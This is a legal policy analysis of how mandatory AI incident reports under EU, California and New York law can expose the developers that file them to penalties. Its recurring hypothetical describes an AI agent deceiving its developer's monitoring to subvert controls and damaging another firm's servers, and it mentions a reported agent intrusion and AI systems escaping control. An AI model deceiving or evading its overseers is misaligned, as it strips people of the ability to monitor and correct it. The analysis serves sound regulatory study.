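# How AI incident reports can be used against the companies that file them: EU, California and New York law

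## What incident reports are for and how they can incriminate

An AI incident report is a notice that an AI system's developer must send to a public authority after the system causes certain kinds of harm or, under some laws, behaves in a way that makes grave harm more likely. The European Union, California and New York have all created such duties since 2024. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had reporting systems long before. In all of these fields, a truthful report may be evidence that its author broke the law (an underlying violation) or fell short of its own published safety promises. The legal risk a developer takes on by filing truthfully is its reporting exposure.

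### Why governments want the reports

California's legislature gave early warning as the reason for incident reports. In the opening findings of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, legislators wrote that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. The findings appear in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in the online archive AGORA.

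Governments also hope that companies will learn from one another's failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested before SB 53, points out that models from different developers may share the same weakness, so a way around one model's safeguards often works on others. An agency that collects reports from every company can spot patterns that no single company could see, and can learn of harms that nobody thought to list in advance.

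Incident reports also help hold companies accountable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that when developers keep their incident records to themselves, outsiders can neither analyse the failures nor hold anyone responsible for them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. An incident report lets an official compare a company's claim with an actual event.

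*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no consensus on whether a report should support a full analysis of causes or merely flag an event worth investigating, and existing forms differ on this. On the European Commission's template, companies mainly give product identifiers and software versions. They also give a likely cause, but the definitive one is left to a later report. The OECD's framework covers causes from the outset, with categories such as human error and failures in the data or the model. The difference matters a great deal to a company's lawyers, because ticking a box for human error might incriminate the company in a way that giving a serial number would not.

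The aims of incident reporting conflict once a report can be used as evidence. Early warning requires developers to report before anyone is sure what happened. Learning from an incident requires them to be candid about its causes, including which safeguard was missing, who knew, and who approved the system anyway. An enforcer (the body that can seek or impose penalties) needs those same facts to prove a case. A developer that expects punishment therefore has a reason to report late, write little, and interpret the definition of a reportable incident as narrowly as it can.

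Some evidence suggests that companies respond this way. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, firms facing liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and they bury forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, where much of the sharing is voluntary. A developer with a statutory duty to report cannot lawfully stay silent, though it still chooses how to word its report. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. That example does not show that fear of liability is the cause, since people also fail to report because they are busy.

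*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which predates these laws, noted that an organisation that shares an incident bears the costs, while everyone else benefits. But removing every consequence of reporting would give up accountability. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that confidential systems like those in aviation could make companies less hesitant to report, but that holding them accountable will probably take some government intervention.

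### Four instruments

The EU has two sets of rules, both under its AI Act of 2024. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain medical devices, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the country where the incident occurred. That regulator must itself take appropriate measures, so the body that receives the report is also an enforcer.

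Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, report instead to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. The Commission enforces these rules. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how its signatories will meet their duties, including what they will put in a report.

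California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. That office cannot fine them; only the state Attorney General can sue for penalties. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses most of California's definitions. Developers report to an office within the Department of Financial Services, and New York's Attorney General brings any action against a developer that misses a report or fails to follow its framework.

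Both states define a frontier model as a broadly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenues, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

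### An example incident

In an invented case, a large frontier developer uses an AI agent internally. The agent deceives the developer's monitoring and damages another company's servers, but nobody is hurt. The developer investigates and finds that it had skipped a check it promised in its published framework.

In this example, the relevant conduct under California and New York law is the agent's deception. Most of their definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, none of which occurred. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The example assumes that the agent's conduct met that standard, but real conduct often may not. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI systems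 that escaped their developers' control, tentatively concludes that nearly all of its incidents fall outside SB 53, the California law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the same of an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face.

The EU definition of a serious incident is based on harm that has happened, including serious harm to property, so the broken servers would matter more under EU law than the deceit.

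### How a report can hurt its author

The most direct danger is that the report proves the underlying violation. In California and New York, a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework is liable to a civil penalty. A sentence in the report admitting the skipped check would be most of the Attorney General's case. Without that sentence, the Attorney General would learn of the omission only from a whistleblower or by luck, because it left no trace outside the company.

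How much a developer has to admit depends on the form. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It has no field for the cause, so a developer could perhaps complete it without mentioning the skipped check, provided the result was not misleading. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* records that the third draft of the EU Code of Practice called for signatories to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. A developer could hardly do that honestly without mentioning the check.

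A report that omits the violation can still lead an enforcer to it. An investigator can use the date and description to decide which logs to demand, which approvals to look for and which employees to interview. The report may never appear in court, because the company's own records may be enough to prove the violation. Article 73 also requires a provider to investigate after reporting, to cooperate with the authorities, and to inform them before altering the system in ways that could obscure the causes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement that providers of AI systems report the results of that investigation, but once the findings exist, the authority knows which company to ask for them.

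An incident report can also show that an earlier public statement was false. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. These developers make such statements routinely, because with each new frontier model they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of other steps they took under the framework. If the developer in the example had announced on its website that it completed every promised check, its incident report would contradict that statement.

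Both laws excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time, and a company that discovered the omission only during its investigation might qualify. But if the old claim stays online after the company files, it can no longer plead ignorance, because the report shows that it knew about the omission.

Finally, a report can supply evidence for private lawsuits. The owner of the damaged servers will want compensation, and a safety check that the developer promised and then skipped is useful evidence of carelessness. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations of the Act, but it preserves their rights and remedies under other law, and SB 53 has a similar clause. The owner could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim, though it may not be able to obtain the report.

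### Kinds of protection

The strongest protection is a use limit, a rule that nobody may use the report against the person who filed it. How much it protects depends on whether it also covers evidence found through the report. If it covers only the document, the Attorney General in the example could not quote the developer's admission but could use it to discover that the record of the check is missing, and rely on that instead. A wider limit would also bar that evidence. American lawyers know this distinction from the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Neither version excuses the violation, so an enforcer who learned of the skipped check from an employee could still act on it.

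Similar rules exist elsewhere. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation occurrences to be reported, but provides for non-punitive treatment of those who report and the removal of identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for Article 73. India's AI governance guidelines envisage a national incident database where companies could report without threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

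A non-admission clause gives less protection. It provides that filing a report does not count as admitting fault or increase the filer's liability. The clause still matters because California and New York both require a developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer in the example has to write, in effect, that its own model deceived it in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. A plaintiff could present that statement as a confession. The clause stops the plaintiff from arguing that the developer must be at fault because it filed a report, but not from using the facts in the report.

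Cooperation credit reduces the penalty for a violation, without excusing it, because the offender reported the matter or helped the authority. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a generous form, in which companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them can receive reduced penalties or even immunity, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. Such credit influences what a company writes only if the company can predict it. If the credit depends entirely on an enforcer's goodwill, the company has little reason to volunteer a damaging fact.

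Confidentiality restricts who may see the report. It usually takes the form of a public-records exemption, which lets an authority refuse requests for a copy from journalists, competitors or anyone else. California has such an exemption, and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, invites developers to submit reports confidentially through a secure portal. The legislature's stated reason for the secrecy was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, not that developers should be shielded from penalties.

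New York's law shows that keeping a report from the public does little to protect the developer from an enforcer. Suppose the developer in the example files a report there that mentions the skipped check. If a newspaper requests the report, the receiving office can refuse, because the RAISE Act exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. The same office "shall consider" sending the report to the Attorney General. If it does, the report stays closed to the newspaper, but the confidentiality provisions do not stop the Attorney General from relying on it. The developer could then face a penalty of up to $1 million, based on that report, for breaking its own framework.

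## California's SB 53: reports to the emergency office and penalties sought by the Attorney General

In California, developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, while the Attorney General enforces the law. This separation may not protect a developer that reports honestly, because nothing in the statute stops the emergency office from passing a report to the Attorney General or the Attorney General from using it in court.

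### What counts as a critical safety incident

The statute, available in full on AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
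- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

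These thresholds exclude some grave events. Suppose a terrorist follows a model's instructions to make a chemical weapon, kills 40 people with it and injures no one else. On the natural reading, the developer has no duty to report the attack, because nobody has stolen the weights or lost control of the model, and the toll is too low for a catastrophic risk to have materialised. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, adds that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk however much damage it does.

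Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt, so it is the main source of early warning. It is also the most demanding for the developer that files.

### Deadlines and contents

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the emergency office. When an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure someone imminently, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explains that the developer must still report to the emergency office within the 15 days. In these cases, the first disclosure may therefore go to people who investigate crimes, and SB 53 sets no conditions on how they use it.

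The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53 partly meets this objection by providing that a developer "may" file an amended report, but the developer has no duty to do so. If the developer in the example incident reports its agent's deception on day 10 and learns of the skipped check on day 30, the reporting section does not require it to tell the emergency office about the check.

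A report must contain four items. The date and the yes-or-no answer about internal use are simple, and the "short and plain statement" of what happened can be neutral. The reasons the incident qualifies are harder to write safely. For a deceptive agent, the developer must explain what the agent did to deceive, which controls it tried to subvert, why this was not a test result, and how the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer can describe the deception without blaming itself, but the increased risk is more awkward to explain because the obvious explanation is often that a safeguard failed.

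An investigator can also use the answer about internal use to decide which part of the developer's framework to check. Every large frontier developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, so that part is relevant if the company reports deception by a model in internal use.

Large frontier developers must also send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Officials should therefore be able to compare an incident report with the latest summary and see, for example, if the summary described the monitoring as sound but the report suggests otherwise.

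### How a report can reach the Attorney General

Section 22757.13(e) says that the Attorney General or the emergency office "may transmit" incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or "appropriate state agencies". It does not name the Attorney General as a recipient. But the Attorney General runs a state department and is the only official who can enforce the law, so that department is very likely an appropriate agency. The provision also allows the Attorney General to pass incident reports on, which makes sense only if the Attorney General can have them. (That wording may be left over from an earlier draft, under which developers reported to the Attorney General directly.)

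The law says the emergency office "may" forward reports, which leaves the decision to the office. Before forwarding one, it must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. It does not have to consider whether the report could lead to a penalty for the developer that filed it, or whether forwarding it will make other developers less candid.

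Access to the report in the example might also be restricted because the report concerns internal use. The emergency office must restrict "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to personnel with a specific need to know. This rule appears next to the provision on risk summaries and may apply only to those. Even if it covers incident reports, a state lawyer investigating a breach of the framework could plausibly claim a need to know.

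### Four grounds for a penalty

Section 22757.15 lists four grounds on which the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer. A truthful incident report can provide evidence for all four, though more for some than for others.

| Ground | What a truthful report might show | Does the good-faith exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a required document in compliant form | An earlier risk summary left out something the law requires | No |
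| Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | An earlier public assurance was wrong | Yes |
| Failing to report an incident as required | The developer filed late | No |
| Failing to comply with its own framework | The developer skipped a promised step | No |

A report is weak evidence that the developer filed late, because the form asks for the date of the incident, while the 15-day deadline runs from its discovery. A long gap between the incident and the filing would prompt questions, but the developer might have discovered the incident only the day before filing.

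An incident report is most dangerous to a developer accused of breaking its own framework, because the published framework already proves what the developer promised. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a legal database's copy of the penalty section, shows no defence for a developer that broke its framework by accident, corrected the problem or reported it voluntarily.

SB 53 exposes developers that write careful, specific frameworks to more risk than those that write vague ones. A promise to run a named test before every internal release is easier to break than a promise to apply "appropriate monitoring", and the breach is easier to prove. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 study of how to implement the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

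Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The statute does not specify how to count violations. Skipping one check on one model is presumably a single violation, but skipping it on five models might count as five. The smallest companies that can face a penalty have just over $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is about 0.2% of that.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report but sets no penalty if they don't. This gap may be an oversight, because a floor analysis for the California Legislature described the reporting duty as falling on large developers, whereas the enacted text applies it to every frontier developer. A smaller company that fails to report might still face penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General seek them for unlawful business practices in general. In January 2026 the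 gap affected very few companies. LawAI identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

### What the good-faith exception covers

The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a sincere belief does not help a developer that had no good grounds for it.

The exception applies only to the subdivision on false or misleading statements. Suppose the developer's safety team honestly and reasonably believed that a colleague had run the promised check, and the company announced that the check was complete. The exception would excuse the announcement, but not the failure to run the check or a report that arrived a day late. For those violations, the developer could still argue that an honest mistake is less severe and deserves a smaller penalty.

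The exception gives some help to developers that report early. The ban on misleading statements is not limited to public statements, so it probably covers what a developer writes to the emergency office. A developer that investigates reasonably but names the wrong cause on day 15 has a defence if the correct cause emerges on day 40. The exception does not protect a developer that identifies the cause correctly, because an accurate admission is not a false statement.

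### No limit on how the state uses a report

SB 53 does not limit how incident reports can be used against the companies that file them, and it has no clause stating that a report is not an admission of fault. The legislature did exempt the reports from California's public-records law, so a court could infer that it omitted the other two protections deliberately.

Developers appear to have only a weak argument that SB 53 implicitly limits the use of their incident reports against them. The argument would rest on Section 5, which requires courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. One of those purposes is prompt reporting, which the threat of penalties discourages. But the legislature's findings also mention accountability, and the penalty section makes no exception for violations that a developer reported itself.

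Section 5 also preserves duties under other laws. For instance, if the agent in the example had exposed customers' personal data, a report to the emergency office would not replace the notices required by California's data-breach law. The only exception for developers is that the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

### How the bill changed in 2025

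In July 2025, the bill would have had the Attorney General both receive the reports and enforce the law. The Assembly committee's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes that version and the amendments the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to. By September, the bill directed the reports to the emergency office instead.

Neither analysis says the change was meant to shield developers from enforcement. The July analysis comes closest to giving a reason when it questions whether the Attorney General could respond quickly to an imminent threat. The solution at that point was to add the 24-hour notice to law enforcement. Both analyses also describe incident reporting as a way to foster cooperation between government and industry, and the July analysis did so when the bill still sent the reports to the Attorney General. This history gives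 developers little basis for reading the transfer as a promise of leniency.

The definition of a critical safety incident narrowed over the same two months:

| Kind of event | July 2025 version, with agreed amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Any such access | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury only |
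| Deception of the developer | Any use of deceptive techniques to subvert controls, outside a test | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Reaching a danger threshold in the developer's own protocol for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |

Under the July version, the example incident would have qualified because the agent deceived its developer. The property damage would also have qualified if the agent's attack on the other company's servers counted as a loss of control. The developer would not have had to argue that the risk of catastrophe had risen. Under the narrower definition, companies have to file many fewer reports, but each deception report is more incriminating because it must explain how the model's conduct demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe.

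The penalties changed in a way that the headline figures obscure. The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million applied only to repeat offenders that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The July amendments set lower ceilings for everyone else:

- $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no such risk, with 30 days to fix a first violation and pay nothing;
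- $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no such risk, or an unknowing one that did;
- $1 million for a first knowing violation that created such a risk.

The enacted law replaced all of this with a single ceiling of $1 million. For a company that unknowingly skipped a check, the ceiling rose tenfold or a hundredfold. This assumes that skipping a check would have violated the July text, which required developers to "implement" their safety protocols. The enacted law also requires them to "comply with" their frameworks. A court may still impose a small penalty for an honest mistake, but the law no longer requires the penalty to be small.

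In a joint letter quoted in the September analysis, the trade groups complained that the bill imposed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to cure violations. The enacted law has no cure period. A right to cure would have helped companies that report honestly, since they could have disclosed a minor lapse and fixed it without paying a fine.

The industry did better on most other points. The September analysis attributes the narrower incident categories, lower maximum penalty and new good-faith exception to efforts to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reported that the law became weaker after lobbying by technology companies. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it would legally require practices that leading companies already followed.

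The July version of the bill would have required developers to describe their safety practices "in specific detail". The September version, which became law, requires only that a framework describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, which makes vague promises easier to defend.

### Two kinds of safe harbor, neither for companies that report

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, the expert study behind SB 53, recommended a safe harbor for outside researchers who test models without permission but in good faith. A safe harbor shields people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Developers' terms of service can expose these researchers to account bans or legal action. The report did not propose immunity for companies that report their own incidents.

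The report did suggest that disclosure could help companies in court. In a passage quoted in the July analysis, it said that common transparency standards and third-party verification would let companies show that they follow best practices, "potentially reducing their liability exposure". That could help a developer with a good record show that it was careful, but it does not help a developer whose disclosure reveals a skipped check.

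SB 53 did not adopt even the protection for researchers. The September amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower rules. The committee's staff pointed out that this left outside testers and auditors unprotected.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) uses the term "safe harbor" for a different part of the Act, the clause that allows developers to comply through a federal standard. The emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and which aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, California treats it as complying with the state's own reporting rules for as long as it does so.

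The clause on federal standards changes where and how a developer reports, but not the consequences of a truthful report. The federal standard need not require any report to California, so the emergency office might never receive one. But a developer that fails to meet the federal standard violates California law, and the framework remains enforceable either way. Reporting under the federal standard would protect a developer from having its report used against it only if the standard itself included that protection.

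### Employees can go to the Attorney General directly

The Attorney General can also get information directly from a developer's employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report violations of law.

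LawAI points out that these rules became stronger because SB 53 made it illegal for companies to break their safety promises. Before 2026, an engineer who revealed that a company had ignored its own safety policy might have had no protection, because ignoring a policy was not necessarily illegal. The engineer in the example who knows about the skipped check can now call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, perhaps before the company decides how to word its incident report. The Attorney General could then ask the emergency office for the report and see whether it mentioned the check.

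Internal complaints can also weaken a company's defense. Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and generally share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee had used the channel to warn about the missing check before the company announced that it had completed every check, the company could hardly argue that its statement was reasonable.

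The state penalty for retaliating against these employees is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a large frontier developer. An employee can also sue, and if they show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

Whistleblowers matter more because SB 53 does not require independent audits. The July amendments would have required them annually from 2030, with summaries sent to the Attorney General, but the September version removed them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Incident reports are another source. With so few others,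 a developer's own account may be among the best evidence the Attorney General gets, and the developer's lawyers will know that when they draft it.

### No published policy on using reports

Neither the emergency office nor the Attorney General appears to have published guidance on how they will use incident reports in enforcement. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of the emergency office, does not explain on its reporting page when the office will share a report with the Attorney General. *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident information as another open design choice.

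LawAI wants the two offices to work closely together and assess potential violations of law. This would make enforcement better informed, because the Attorney General may not know that an incident has occurred, and it is unclear whether the emergency office can compel a company to change its behaviour. It would also make incident reports a regular source of cases. The Attorney General's office is preparing to handle such material. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

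California's rules may soon change. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### The example incident in California

If the agent's deception qualifies as a critical safety incident, the developer in the example has 15 days from discovering it to tell the emergency office. The 24-hour rule does not apply because nobody faces imminent death or injury. By day 15, the developer also knows about the skipped check.

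The company has three options. It can file a candid report that mentions the check. It can file a bare report that covers the four required items accurately and omits the check, without implying that all its safeguards were in place. Or it can break the law by filing nothing.

By a rough calculation, a developer that has breached its framework faces lower expected penalties for staying silent than for reporting candidly if the chance of discovery is below 50%. This assumes that each violation costs the full $1 million and that the Attorney General always sees and acts on candid reports. It ignores lawsuits, reputation and any earlier false statements. A candid report then costs the developer $1 million, for the breach. A developer that stays silent risks two penalties, for the breach and for the missing report, but only if the Attorney General finds out some other way. If the chance of that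 is 30%, the expected cost is 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000.

The bare report is usually better still. It removes the penalty for failing to report, but it gives the Attorney General a date and a description to start from. If that raises the chance of discovering the skipped check from 30% to 50%, the expected cost is $500,000. The bare report has a lower expected cost than silence unless it more than doubles the chance of discovery, and its expected cost is never higher than the candid report's.

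On these assumptions, SB 53 gives the developer a reason to file a report but also to omit the fact that would best explain what went wrong. The Attorney General could change these incentives by promising lower penalties to developers that admit violations in their reports. The statute leaves room for this because it sets only a maximum penalty and ties the amount to severity, but a developer cannot count on a lower penalty without a published policy.

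## New York's RAISE Act: a shorter deadline and a direct route to the Attorney General

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, copies most of California's law, including its definition of a critical safety incident. But New York gives developers three days to report instead of fifteen, and the office that receives the report must consider passing it to the Attorney General.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* says her approval depended on the legislature passing agreed amendments to bring the Act closer to California's law. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed and replaced the December text. Under the original bill, developers would have reported to the Attorney General, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety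 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists the December version's maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York, like California, moved the reports away from the enforcer and cut the maximum penalties while negotiating the law.

Legislators did win a tougher reporting rule than the governor had proposed. She wanted California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty that begins when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

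The two states also differ on how specific a developer's frontier AI framework must be. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nevertheless calls the required frameworks identical. A company that writes a single framework for both states has to meet New York's standard, which means making more detailed promises that are easier to break.

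### The 72-hour clock

Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the deadline runs from when the developer either determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Presumably the earlier moment counts, since otherwise a company could postpone its deadline by never reaching a conclusion. California's 15 days run from discovery, which gives a company's lawyers more room to argue that it suspects an incident but has not yet discovered one.

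When an incident involves a deceptive agent, the facts have to support every part of the definition. An engineer who finds that an agent falsified its activity log has good evidence of deception on the first day. The company might need another week to determine whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it could argue that the clock started only then. The Attorney General could respond by citing the engineers' messages to each other from the first day. The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, so an engineer's message might start the clock before any lawyer has seen it.

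The short deadline can protect a developer. After three days it may know that its agent deceived the monitoring system but not why, so it cannot admit to a skipped check that nobody has found. But it may guess at the cause. Suppose it writes on the second day, without checking anything, that its safeguards worked as designed, and learns on the twentieth that they did not. The good-faith exception, which New York shares with California, would probably not cover that statement. The developer's lawyers will probably advise it to describe the event and not the causes. It may amend the report later but, as in California, does not have to.

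Because reasonable belief is enough, companies will also report some events that turn out not to be critical safety incidents. The Act has no procedure for withdrawing a report, and a report of a false alarm can still reveal that the company broke a promise. In comments on the same department's cybersecurity rules, the US Chamber of Commerce (2023) predicted that proposed notification triggers would lead to overreporting, and asked for legal protection for companies that could show they had complied. The RAISE Act has no such protection, and adding it would not help the developer in the example incident, because that developer did not comply.

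### How reports reach the Attorney General

Developers report to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, will oversee the Act's rollout as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

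Unlike California's emergency office, which has no power to punish, DIGIT can fine large frontier developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a registration statement or to correct false information in one. These statements cover details such as ownership, addresses and contacts, so an incident report would rarely expose a fault in them. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for a late incident report or a breach of a developer's framework.

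Section 1422(5) reverses California's priorities. California's emergency office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before it forwards a report. In New York, DIGIT "may consider" those risks, but it "shall consider" sending the report to the Attorney General, "as appropriate". DIGIT does not have to make a referral, give reasons or decide by any date.

The section also lists factors that DIGIT may weigh before sharing a report with any government body. They include the incident's severity, any continuing risk, and "legal or regulatory obligations", which an official could read as covering a breach that the report reveals. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention whether the developer was candid.

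Attorney General Letitia James has created a team that can act on referrals. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, announced on November 17, will lead enforcement of the Act. It will also provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office.

Employees can also report violations to James's office. In September 2026 it publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers, according to Spangler. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so an engineer in New York who reports a skipped check has to rely on the state's general employment law for protection.

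DIGIT may send reports to "other governmental entities", which the Act does not limit to New York agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that states could share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. California's Attorney General might then see a developer's New York and California reports and notice any differences between them.

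A developer that follows a designated federal standard might never have to report to California, but New York still requires it to send DIGIT a copy of any report the standard requires at the same time as it reports to federal authorities.

### Can one incident bring both levels of penalty?

The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The penalties have the same four grounds and apply only to large frontier developers, as in California.

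The Act does not define "subsequent". The word could mean any violation after the first, even if the Attorney General includes them all in one lawsuit. Or it could mean a violation committed after a court has penalised the developer, as in many laws on repeat offenders. The first reading fits the text better, because the section does not mention an earlier judgment.

On that reading, one incident can bring both levels of penalty. In the example, the skipped check is the first violation, and the announcement that every check was complete is a subsequent one unless the good-faith exception applies. If the developer also reports late, the maximum total penalty is $7 million, compared with $3 million in California.

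The higher penalty for later violations makes failing to report riskier. Under the same assumptions as in the California calculation, a candid report costs the developer $1 million if the skipped check is the only underlying violation. A developer that files nothing risks $4 million, with $1 million for the check and $3 million for the missing report. Filing nothing is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is below 25%, compared with 50% in California.

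The effect is weaker for developers that have more to hide or have already been penalized. The table shows how low the chance of discovery must be for silence to have a lower expected cost than a candid report.

| Developer's position | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| One skipped check, no earlier violations | 50% | 25% |
| One skipped check and one false statement that the good-faith exception does not excuse | 67% | 57% |
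| One skipped check, after a penalty for an earlier violation | 50% | 50% |

None of this gives the developer a reason to mention the check. As in California, a bare report that omits it usually has a lower expected cost than a candid one. If a court adopted the repeat-offender reading, the first two rows for New York would match California's.

### The right to blame someone else

Section 1427(3) preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. In the example, if the agent broke into the other company's servers through a flaw that company had neglected to fix, the developer could argue that the company was partly to blame for the damage.

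This does not restrict what anyone may do with the report, so it is not a use limit. It also does not address the violations that the Attorney General can penalise, which do not depend on harm. The developer broke its framework when it skipped the check, and would have done so even if the agent had never touched the servers. At most, a court that blamed the owner for the damage might consider the violation less severe and set a lower penalty.

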